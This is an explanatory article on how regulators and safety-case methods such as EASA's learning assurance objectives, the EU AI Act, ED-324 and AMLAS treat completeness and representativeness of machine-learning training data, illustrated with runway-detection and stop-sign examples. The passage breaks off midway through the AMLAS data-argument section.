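# Completeness and representativeness of training data in the assurance of machine learning

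## Why does aviation ask for evidence about training data?

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model, often a neural network, until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. To make software that finds a runway in a camera image, for example, developers train a network on images in which people have marked the runway. Aviation companies are working on machine-learning components for landing guidance, taxiing and aircraft trajectory prediction.

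Regulators approve safety-related equipment before it flies. For components built with machine learning, they have begun to ask for evidence about the training data, which older software did not need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a developer to show that the training examples cover all the conditions in which the component will operate (completeness), in roughly the proportions that occur in service (representativeness). Developers who use methods for writing safety cases, such as AMLAS from the University of York, need similar evidence.

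EASA set out its vocabulary in Issue 02 of a Concept Paper, guidance that anticipates future rules. It published Issue 02 on 6 March 2024, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. EASA has since released a Proposed Issue 03 for a ten-week consultation, and still described it as proposed in a September 2026 conference paper (EASA, 2026).

### How engineers assure conventional airborne software

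Airborne software normally goes through the process in DO-178C, a standard published by the American body RTCA and known in Europe as ED-12C. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes this process. Engineers start from system requirements, derive high-level requirements that state what the software must do, and break those down into low-level requirements that guide the coding. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) notes that low-level requirements often contain pseudo-code or formulas, so that the programmer has little left to interpret. Every piece of code traces back to a requirement. The amount of evidence needed depends on the software's development assurance level, the highest of which, level A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Evidence about the high-level requirements may be enough at level D, but from level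 C upwards the developer needs evidence at every level of requirement.

Testers write tests from the requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs, and then measure how much of the code those tests run. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the simplest measure, statement coverage, which reaches 100% when the tests run every statement at least once. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), deals with decisions that combine several conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code deploys the spoilers when the wheels carry weight and the throttle is idle, MC/DC takes three runs: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

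Coverage of this kind is informative because people wrote each branch to handle a case they had thought of. If no requirements-based test has run a branch, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

### What changes when software learns from examples

Banks and Ashmore use the example of a fictional drone that lands on unprepared strips, where the usual weight switch on the wheels is not feasible. The high-level requirement is easy to write. The software must use acceleration, height and airspeed to classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. In a conventional project, developers would then write low-level requirements with thresholds and formulas. With a neural network, they use recordings of landings instead, so Banks and Ashmore treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements.

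If that is right, the data should be checked as closely as a specification. Banks and Ashmore take the seven checks that DO-178C applies to low-level requirements and derive nine properties of the data that a developer needs confidence in. For instance, the data should be sufficient, unbiased and internally consistent, and should include sensor failures as well as normal landings. Some of these properties can be hard to achieve. A very smooth landing in the wet can produce almost the same readings as flight but have a different label, so the designer may have to add a sensor. Where the data are sparse, the operator may have to restrict the drone's use until someone collects more. Banks and Ashmore present the nine properties as necessary but do not claim that they are enough.

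The analogy is limited, though, because a written rule about heights below 50 feet covers all of those heights, while a training example concerns one input, and training does not guarantee the right output even there. What the network does between the examples also depends on its structure and on the learning algorithm. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a case involving networks that suggest manoeuvres to a car on a motorway. The networks were required never to suggest a large leftward velocity when another vehicle was on the left, and the team checked that the training data contained no such behaviour. It then trained six networks of different sizes on the same data and tried to compute the highest leftward velocity each could suggest in that situation. For five of them, this ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second. For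 the largest, the search ran out of time, and the team could prove only that the velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. Not every network could guarantee the safety property, so even this single case study shows that training data free of unsafe behaviour do not guarantee a safe network.

Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because every input runs the same lines of code, mostly repeated multiplications and additions. Differences in behaviour come from the learned numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) tested fifteen networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code lines in each. The same inputs strongly activated only 0.3% to 33% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, and 2.5% to 3.9% in the three driving networks. Full code coverage therefore shows almost nothing about whether a network behaves correctly.

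MC/DC is no more useful for neural networks. Cheng and colleagues point out that a network whose neurons use a smooth function contains no branches, so one test satisfies the criterion. If the neurons use the common ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron contains a branch, and the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

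Researchers have proposed substitutes that count neurons instead of lines. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, offers four criteria modelled on MC/DC. The evidence that such measures reflect the quality of a test is weak. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment on one image classifier, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. It compared an MC/DC-style measure with the share of adversarial inputs (images altered to cause an error) in each set. The correlation was −0.54, but it should have been positive if higher coverage meant more such inputs. This result covers only one network and one kind of error, but five other structural measures in the same paper showed no clear positive correlation either.

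One way around the problem is to test every possible input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks for which a developer can check every valid input vector against a formal specification. This is impossible for a network that takes camera images, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible forms.

The industry's own diagnosis is similar. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE compared existing standards with machine-learning practice in a Statement of Concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988. EUROCAE publishes it as ER-022, dated 31 December 2020. The committee's slides for an August 2025 meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain that people design conventional software for other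 people to read, and its source code traces to functional requirements, whereas a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to a functional need. The standard intended to close this gap, ED-324/ARP6983, was then a draft with a target date of June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 (2026) still listed it as under development.

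EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned, documented activities meant to give confidence that a machine-learning component was trained and verified well enough for its intended use. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left arm to the code and tests running up the right arm to the finished system. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the work goes down and up twice. Developers first derive data requirements from the component's requirements, collect and prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify the converted model. Traditional methods still apply at the top of the W, where the component meets the rest of the system, and the new methods apply lower down.

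### The vocabulary, applied to a runway detector

One example is a network that finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera during an approach. EASA's Concept Paper includes a real project of this type, a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean. The values in the following table are fictional.

| Parameter | Five levels |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway (nautical miles) | 0.5–1, 1–1.5, 1.5–2, 2–2.5, 2.5–3 |
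| Lateral offset from the centreline | far left, left, centred, right, far right |
| Vertical angle of the approach | 2°, 2.5°, 3°, 3.5°, 4° |
| Visibility (kilometres) | 6–8, 8–10, 10–15, 15–20, over 20 |
| Sun position | low ahead, low left, low right, low behind, high |
| Runway type | asphalt with fresh or worn markings, concrete with fresh or worn markings, unmarked |

The table is a simple operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the machine-learning component itself is designed to work. Its six parameters have five levels each, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. A full ODD also includes how often the values occur and how they depend on each other. This one has no dependencies, since even the lowest visibility exceeds the greatest distance.

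The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole system. The landing system might work in one-kilometre visibility because radio guidance takes over from the camera, and its OD would then be wider than the ODD. In other respects the ODD is more detailed. EASA mentions parameters that matter only to the component, such as camera blur caused by vibration.

Developers divide their images into three datasets. The training data determine the network's internal numbers, the validation data help to choose between candidate networks, and the test data measure the performance of the chosen one. EASA wants the three datasets to share no data and to have a certain level of statistical independence. If a developer put one of two consecutive frames from an approach in the training data and the other in the test data, the files would be different, but the network would be tested on nearly the same picture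 it was trained on.

EASA's glossary names individual inputs according to their place in the ODD. An edge case has a rare value on one parameter, such as an unmarked runway. A corner case has rare values on at least two, such as an unmarked runway with the sun low ahead, if both are rare. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter, such as an image taken in a visibility of two kilometres. An inlier is an error that looks like valid data, such as a distance in kilometres entered as nautical miles.

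A novelty is more troublesome. It lies within the ranges of all the listed parameters, but would fall outside the ODD if the developers had described the ODD correctly, with at least one more parameter. Snow on the runway could produce a novelty, because the table has no parameter for snow, and the distance, the visibility and the other four values may all be ordinary.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, pictures from a replacement camera that reproduces colours differently might be out-of-distribution even if every parameter is in range and the ODD has no fault.

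The terms "edge case" and "corner case" do not yet have uniform definitions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), whose approach feeds into the draft ED-324, defines them by extreme values instead of rarity. Under this definition, an image at exactly three nautical miles, the limit of the range, is an edge case even though every normal approach passes through that point. An unmarked runway may be rare, but it is not an edge case because it is not the extreme of any range. A developer who reports good results on edge cases should therefore say which definition applies.

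Kaakai and colleagues also show how the ODD itself can be wrong. In their example, the ODD for a take-off function covers speeds only up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Either the developers meant to exclude such aircraft or they missed a requirement, and in the second case the mistake shows up in operation.

### Why completeness and representativeness are separate demands

A dataset is complete, in EASA's definition, if it "sufficiently" covers the whole ODD, and the developer's own data quality requirements specify what is sufficient. It is representative if the distribution of its key characteristics resembles that of the inputs in the intended application. A dataset can meet either condition and fail the other. Reduce the runway example to two levels of visibility and two positions of the sun, and suppose that a developer has two datasets of 1,000 images:

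| Condition | Share of real approaches | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, sun behind | 70% | 250 | 700 |
| Clear, sun ahead | 20% | 250 | 201 |
| Hazy, sun behind | 9.9% | 250 | 99 |
| Hazy, sun ahead | 0.1% | 250 | 0 |

Dataset A is complete because it contains every combination, but it gives haze with the sun ahead 250 times its real share. Dataset B follows the real proportions almost exactly but has no examples of that combination. Even careful collection could produce B, because a random sample of 1,000 approaches has about a 37% chance of missing a condition that occurs in one approach in a thousand.

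Suppose that the network always fails in haze with the sun ahead and never otherwise, and that its true error rate is 0.1%. A test on dataset A would reveal the fault but give an error rate of 25%, which is far too high. A test on dataset B would give an error rate of zero, which is nearly right but misses the fault. A regulator has reason to want data that both reveals faults and shows how often they occur.

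A developer who asserts that a dataset is both complete and representative for a stated ODD makes a coverage claim. Taken literally, the claim concerns images that already exist, and the camera will almost never produce any of them again. The data will contain many images similar to those from an ordinary approach in clear weather, so it seems reasonable to expect similar performance there. It may contain none similar to the snow-covered runway, although all six parameters are in range and the dataset may have passed every check. What, then, can we infer from a coverage claim about an input that is in no dataset?

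## What do the aviation documents require?

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper gives the most detailed description in aviation of what a developer has to do before making a coverage claim. It sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company that asks for approval. For many of them, EASA adds an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. The letters in an objective's number show the stage of the work. DA objectives deal mainly with requirements, DM with data management, LM with the learning process, and IMP with putting the model on the aircraft's computer.

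The objectives are not law. EASA says they are usable but are not yet definitive or detailed guidance. But it can refer to them in the documents it writes for an individual certification project, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

### Describing the operating conditions

The chain starts with DA-03, under which the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. For the runway detector, the applicant produces the table of six parameters with their ranges, adds any dependencies between them, and links the parameters to the conditions for the whole landing system. Visibility has an obvious counterpart among those conditions, but camera blur has none, if the developers add it to the table.

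The ODD's ranges are often narrower than the OD's, but EASA allows them to be wider in exceptional cases if this improves the model's performance. For example, the landing system might use the detector only within three nautical miles, but the developers might include images from 3.5 to train the network on both sides of the limit.

Defining the ODD takes several rounds, and EASA suggests that developers could stop when the model meets some of its performance requirements. The ODD then depends partly on what the model does well. If the detector keeps failing on unmarked runways, the team can remove them from the ODD and leave those approaches to other equipment. This is reasonable as long as something else on the aircraft can tell that the runway is unmarked and switch the detector off, but it also makes the dataset more complete without any new images.

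Some parameters, such as "worn markings" in the runway table, have no natural scale and are defined by meaning. EASA notes that camera-based systems in particular need such parameters. Two people may disagree about whether markings are worn, so the number of such images in the dataset can depend on who labelled them.

Under DA-04, the applicant writes the data quality requirements (DQRs). EASA lists the topics they should address, including the relevance and origin of the data, the labelling, accuracy and resolution, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and independence between the datasets. It leaves the content to the applicant. An extract for the runway detector might look like this, with fictional values:

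| Topic | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | At least 30 images for every combination of two parameter values |
| Representativeness | The share of images in each visibility band is within two percentage points of its share in five years of weather records |
| Labelling | Two people mark the corners of each runway, and their marks differ by at most three pixels |
| Independence | All images from one approach go into the same dataset |
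| Traceability | Every image has a record of the flight, the camera and all later changes |

EASA anticipates that the data quality requirements could be stricter for components with a higher assurance level. For independence, it gives the example that some overlap between the test data and the other datasets might be acceptable for a low-criticality component but not for a more critical one. It gives no similar example for completeness. A developer who moves from level D to level C therefore knows that the requirements may tighten, but not whether 30 images per combination should become 60 or 3,000.

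Under DA-07, the applicant should validate all these requirements. According to the MOC, experts on the aircraft system and on the machine-learning component should review whether the ODD parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. This review should reveal that the runway table has no parameter for snow. EASA tells the reviewers to consider elements such as weather conditions and the period of the year, but it does not tell them how to search for a missing parameter or when they have searched enough.

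The review matters because most later steps compare the data with the ODD. If the experts overlook snow, the developers have no reason to collect images of it.

Some requirements, such as a limit on camera blur, may not follow from any requirement on the landing system. EASA calls these derived requirements. As a further safeguard, the applicant should pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system (DA-08 and DA-09). Those people may know, for instance, that the aircraft vibrates most with its flaps fully extended, as they are on final approach.

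### Collecting, dividing and checking the data

Under DM-01, the applicant identifies data sources and collects data in accordance with the ODD and the DQRs. For the runway detector, the sources could be test flights, recordings bought from airlines and images from a simulator. The applicant may use only a sample of a source, but should then make sure that the sample is also complete and representative. The sampling method affects which of the two is easier to achieve. Simple random sampling tends to keep the real proportions but can miss rare conditions. Stratified sampling, which draws a chosen number of images from each condition, includes the rare conditions but can distort the proportions.

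EASA allows developers to fill gaps in the data with altered copies of existing images or with synthetic data. For example, mirroring an image moves the sun from the left to the right and fills another cell in the table. But it also reverses the number painted on the runway, and the clouds, terrain and wear are the same as in the original, so the network learns less from the copy than it would from another flight.

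When developers clean the data, they can lose the examples they most need. If glare hides half of the runway in a few images, someone might mistake them for faulty recordings and delete them, although the detector will have to cope with glare in service. EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers among the possible sources of error, and wants a mechanism that keeps the data in line with the DQRs after every change.

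The applicant then divides the data into training, validation and test datasets, as DM-06 requires. EASA asks for particular attention to the completeness and representativeness of each of the three. If "complete" meant one image for each of the 15,625 combinations in the runway table, the three datasets together would need at least 46,875 images, with every combination appearing in each dataset. For a rare condition, there may be too few independent examples to divide well. A team with recordings of only four approaches to an unmarked runway with the sun low ahead has thousands of frames but four independent examples, so one dataset can have two of them and the other two datasets get one each.

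An evenly spread dataset, like dataset A in the earlier example, is not representative. EASA wants both completeness and representativeness, and does not say which takes priority if a developer cannot achieve both. More data can help. In that example, a random sample of 100,000 approaches would contain about 100 cases of haze with the sun ahead, in the right proportion. But 100,000 approaches are expensive to record, and a full ODD will contain combinations much rarer than haze with the sun ahead.

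DM-07 covers verification of the data throughout data management. The applicant produces records showing that the data meet each DQR, and keeps a trail from the final datasets back to their sources so that someone else can reproduce every operation. EASA suggests several methods for measuring completeness and representativeness, such as counting the data points in each part of the ODD and running statistical tests on the distributions.

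Drawing on MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on the approval of machine-learning applications, EASA says that applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and tools. It does not expect any one method to be enough. The assessment usually takes extensive expert work and judgement. One of the main difficulties is that developers rarely have reliable information about how often different situations occur in the operational design domain (ODD).

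EASA warns against justifying a representativeness result after the fact. The applicant should first set requirements for choosing and checking the technique used to assess representativeness. Otherwise, a team could run five statistical tests and report only the one its images pass.

### Going back over the work

Near the end of development, EASA asks for "verification of verification", a check that the earlier checks were adequate. Under DM-08, the part that covers data, the applicant must confirm that it identified the input space correctly, reassess the ODD, and confirm that all three datasets meet their requirements. The applicant must also show that the test data cover the whole ODD, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

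The reassessment gives the developers a second chance to notice the missing snow. They are in a better position than the experts who did the first review, because they have seen where the model fails. If many of the errors come from one airport in January, someone may look at the pictures and see why. But by this late stage, the team has to add a parameter, collect winter images and train the network again. EASA warns that going back may invalidate the test data, in which case the team also needs a new, independent test dataset.

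Under LM-16 and IMP-12, the applicant should evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", first for the trained model and then for the complete component. The runway table has six parameters and therefore 15 pairs. Each pair has 25 combinations of values, so this seems to mean that the applicant produces results for 375 combinations, such as "visibility 6–8 kilometres and sun low ahead".

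Covering every pair takes far fewer tests than covering all 15,625 combinations, but it can miss failures that occur only when three parameters combine. For example, the test data could include haze with the sun low ahead, haze over worn concrete, and worn concrete with the sun low ahead, but no image with all three. EASA also gives no minimum number of images for a pair. One image in each of the 375 cells would arguably satisfy the wording, although a single success in haze is very weak evidence of the error rate in haze.

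DM-08 asks for test data that cover the *whole* ODD, but it is unclear whether covering all pairs satisfies this. If it does, 375 combinations are enough. If every combination of values has to appear, the applicant needs 15,625, and more if it divides the ranges more finely. EASA leaves the applicant to propose an interpretation.

The ODD can also go out of date when a company uses an approved model somewhere else. EASA lists which objectives apply again when, for example, a function approved for one airport moves to another. The company should revisit DA-03 with a focus on the boundaries of the existing parameters, since EASA expects in principle that no new parameter will appear. EASA does not expect a new expert review under DA-07. If the function moves from southern Spain to northern Norway, snow becomes an ordinary winter condition, but a DA-03 review focused on existing parameters,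 with no new DA-07 review, would not prompt anyone to add snow to the table. The company must still collect data for the changed conditions and reassess the ODD under DM-08, so it may catch the mistake there.

### What EASA leaves to judgement

EASA does not set a threshold for completeness or representativeness anywhere in this chain. This is reasonable because a network with six numerical inputs and a network that reads camera images need very different amounts of data, so any single figure would be arbitrary for one of them. A level of detail that is right for visibility might also be much too coarse for the position of the sun, where a change of a few degrees can blind a camera.

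The applicant therefore largely writes the standard for its own data, and EASA decides whether to accept it. If the applicant thinks 30 images per pair are enough and a specialist at EASA wants 300, neither can point to a text that settles it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly complains that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for achieving its objectives, and proposes its own processes for working out the ODD.

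At this stage, EASA will not accept online learning, in which a model continues to adjust itself in operation, and the applicant has to confirm that its system cannot do this. The chain of objectives depends on this exclusion. An applicant can verify the data that shaped a model only if it knows what those data are, and a model that learned in flight would keep adding data that nobody had checked.

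### The proposed rules and the AI Act

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment that contains proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the specifications as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

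The consultation lasted three months, and the draft covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to bring the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. This is a big job because the terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground equipment, among others. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, and its overview of recent work did not mention the second NPA.

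In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, describes the NPA's proposed requirements as high-level and independent of any particular technology. If so, the NPA is unlikely to contain what Issue 02 lacks, such as a minimum number of images for each condition, because its requirements must also apply to systems that don't use images.

Article 10 of the AI Act deals with data. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 10(2), providers must look for gaps in the data and work out how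 to deal with them. They must also examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. Waller quotes the passage on biases in slides linking the Act to EASA's ethics objectives.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft equipment only indirectly. Article 108 requires EU lawmakers to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 10, into account when they make certain aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. An applicant would therefore meet Article 10's requirements as the aviation rules set them out.

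The two texts use nearly the same words, but completeness is relative to the ODD for EASA and to the intended purpose under the AI Act. The difference could matter for the runway detector. A dataset without snow is complete for an ODD that does not mention snow, but it hardly seems complete for finding runways in Norway. However, the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, so a provider could exclude snow from the purpose too. The provider would at least have to do so openly, whereas a parameter can be left out of an ODD by oversight.

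The Act is no more precise about quantities than EASA. "Sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" leave as much room for judgement as "the necessary level", and perhaps more, because a developer could argue that a gap is acceptable if nobody could reasonably have filled it. Accepting the gap may be fair to the developer, but it doesn't make the detector any more reliable in conditions missing from the data.

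### What changes in Proposed Issue 03

EASA is also extending the existing guidance that the NPA builds on. It released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons with explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human user may be somewhere else or not involved in the operation.

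Issue 02 requires datasets to be complete and representative. Proposed Issue 03, with its wider scope, extends this requirement to training scenarios and knowledge bases, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the document's foreword and introduction. In both issues, confidence has to come from the material that shaped the model, together with evidence that the model works in situations it has not seen.

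The blog post also reports that EASA now describes the OD and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace a learned model's output to a requirement, but they can show that it occurred within the conditions they designed the model for. This makes the ODD even more important than it is in Issue 02, so an omission such as snow becomes a more serious problem.

Another new idea, which EASA calls net safety benefit, could affect the data indirectly. An AI system that clearly makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, within limits. EASA would not allow this where a failure could have the most catastrophic effects. If the DQRs still depend on the assurance level, as anticipated in Issue 02, a system with a proven benefit might also face looser data requirements. There is a case for this, since delaying such a system allows accidents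 it would have prevented. But the evidence for the benefit would come from particular conditions, and could easily omit the same ones as the training data.

### The industry standard

EASA expects industry to supply some of the missing detail. In Issue 02, it says that relevant industry standards should define the ODD parameters, and that the MOC for the DQRs will need refinement as those standards progress. For the DQRs, it names the joint committee that is writing ED-324/ARP6983.

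That standard has missed its target date of June 2026. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. As of October 2026, the EUROCAE working group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Three supporting reports, including one on use cases, have a target date of 30 June 2027. Developers may therefore have the standard for six months before they see official examples of its use.

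The first issue will also be limited to supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. SAE International and EUROCAE say that developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level above C. A runway detector whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore be out of scope, regardless of the quality of its data.

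Similarly, EASA will at first accept only applications in which no part of a machine-learning component is at level A or B, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. This limit probably does more for safety at present than any of the data objectives. Under it, the argument about how much data is enough concerns, for now, functions whose failure would not be catastrophic.

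### The position of the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The agency uses its existing processes wherever it can, rather than starting from a general list of objectives as EASA did. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the American approach "applications first" and the European one "standards first". When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant agree on an answer in an issue paper, a document specific to that project. The FAA intends broader standards to follow once it has learned from real cases.

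Some of the roadmap's principles resemble EASA's position. The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service, and its first approvals will be for learned AI. It also wants developers to start with low-criticality functions and to rely on consensus standards from bodies such as SAE and EUROCAE. ED-324/ARP6983 could therefore fill gaps in both the US and Europe.

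The main example so far is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D. In a white paper submitted to the FAA, Collins described the network's design and ODD, explained how it had collected and prepared the training data, and gave test results showing that the model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper.

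The subjects are much the same as in EASA's chain, but data coverage is easy to achieve for the altitude function. A conventional algorithm already does the job, so developers can presumably use it to calculate the right answer for almost any input and fill any gaps they find in the data. The developers of a runway detector have no such algorithm. To cover a combination such as haze and a low sun, they have to wait for both to occur on the same day or rely on a simulator to render them correctly. Approval of the altitude function is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the FAA would want for a camera-based system.

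## What do AMLAS and other safety-case methods require?

EASA gives applicants a list of objectives. In other fields, such as nuclear power and medical devices, developers often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. The journal article *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised version.

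AMLAS has six stages. Developers define the scope of the assurance, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template for one part of the safety argument. They can also return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the model fails in fog, they may have to change the requirements or collect more data. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning.

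A coverage claim would belong in Stage 3, data management, but its content depends on decisions from the first two stages.

### How a safety requirement becomes a data requirement

Paterson and colleagues give a worked example of a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. A network puts a box and a label on every sign it finds in each camera frame. The safety engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They also consider how often the car meets a stop sign, how many frames the camera records of each one, and how much distance the car needs to stop. They conclude that the network must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

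In Stage 2, the team translates these requirements into something a machine-learning developer can measure. In the example, the network needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit. The network also has to reach this score across a range of conditions:

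| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

The table serves the same purpose as the ODD table for the runway detector. It has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and one Stage 3 data requirement is to obtain samples for every combination that can occur.

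Snow is missing here too, although the car is meant to drive in the UK. Snow that covers part of a sign would count as obscuration, but the table does not include falling snow. The table is only an illustration, and Paterson and colleagues say that a safety case must justify the choice of features. But a similar road-sign example in the 2021 guidance does include light and heavy snow, so even people who have thought of a condition before can leave it out.

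### What the four properties demand

In Stage 3 of AMLAS, developers write data requirements that address four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. These properties come from a literature survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson later co-wrote AMLAS.

Relevance is how well the data match the setting where the model will be used. For a model that reads X-rays in UK hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring images typical of the machines in use there, because other machines may process images differently. Developers may use data from a similar setting, such as an experimental version of a car, but they have to explain why the differences don't matter.

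Completeness means that the data cover all the dimensions of variation in the safety requirements. The 2021 road-sign example has 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, or 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the dataset has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps. The developers should identify them and explain why the system is safe despite them. The number of gaps also depends on how finely the team divides each dimension. Measuring occlusion in steps of 5% instead of 10% would give 31,605 combinations to fill with the same images.

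Accuracy largely concerns labels. If a network has to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, the people who label the images need to know which part of a pedestrian to mark. The guidance suggests the part closest to the road. Poor labels can cause a large share of a model's errors. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when the same three specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote.

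Balance concerns the number of samples of each class or condition of interest. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. They think there should have been a requirement for gender balance, since doctors would use the model for women as well. Some classes are too rare for equal numbers to be possible, and developers then have to justify the remaining imbalance.

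### Three datasets and a paper trail

The team produces development, internal test and verification datasets. The development data include what EASA calls training and validation data. The developers use the internal test data to compare candidate models. Nobody runs a model on the verification data until the developers think it is fit for release.

The developers never see the verification data. If they knew which images a model fails on, they could train one that gets those images right and still has the same general weakness. How independent the verification has to be depends on how critical the model is. For one model, data from a different hospital may be enough, while another may need a separate team or even a separate organisation.

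People who collect verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using its high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. This situation is within the car's operating domain, but recordings of normal driving are unlikely to include it.

Paterson and colleagues add that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to contain too many difficult cases. This is hard to reconcile with their template for the data argument, which includes the claim that all three datasets meet the data requirements, including those for balance and completeness. A team could avoid the contradiction by writing separate requirements for the verification data, though the worked example doesn't include any.

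Stage 3 also leaves a set of documents, which AMLAS identifies by letter:

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| L: data requirements | What the data must be like |
| M: data requirements justification report | Why meeting these requirements would be enough |
| Q: data generation log | How the team collected, processed and augmented the data, and why it did so in that way |
| S: data validation results | How the data compare with each requirement, with reasons for any shortfall |
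| T: data argument | The finished argument, with references to the other documents |

### The data argument, claim by claim

Developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into narrower claims until there is evidence for every branch. The top claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It has two sub-claims:

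- G3.2: The data *requirements* are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report.
- G3.3: The *data* meet those requirements. This claim branches into one claim for each of the four properties, and the evidence for each is in the validation results. The data generation log provides the context.

The developers also have to justify their choice of the four properties themselves.

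G3.2 is only the claim that a suitable model is possible. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, and the motorway experiment by Cheng and colleagues also suggests this.

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues fill in the four claims under G3.3 like this:

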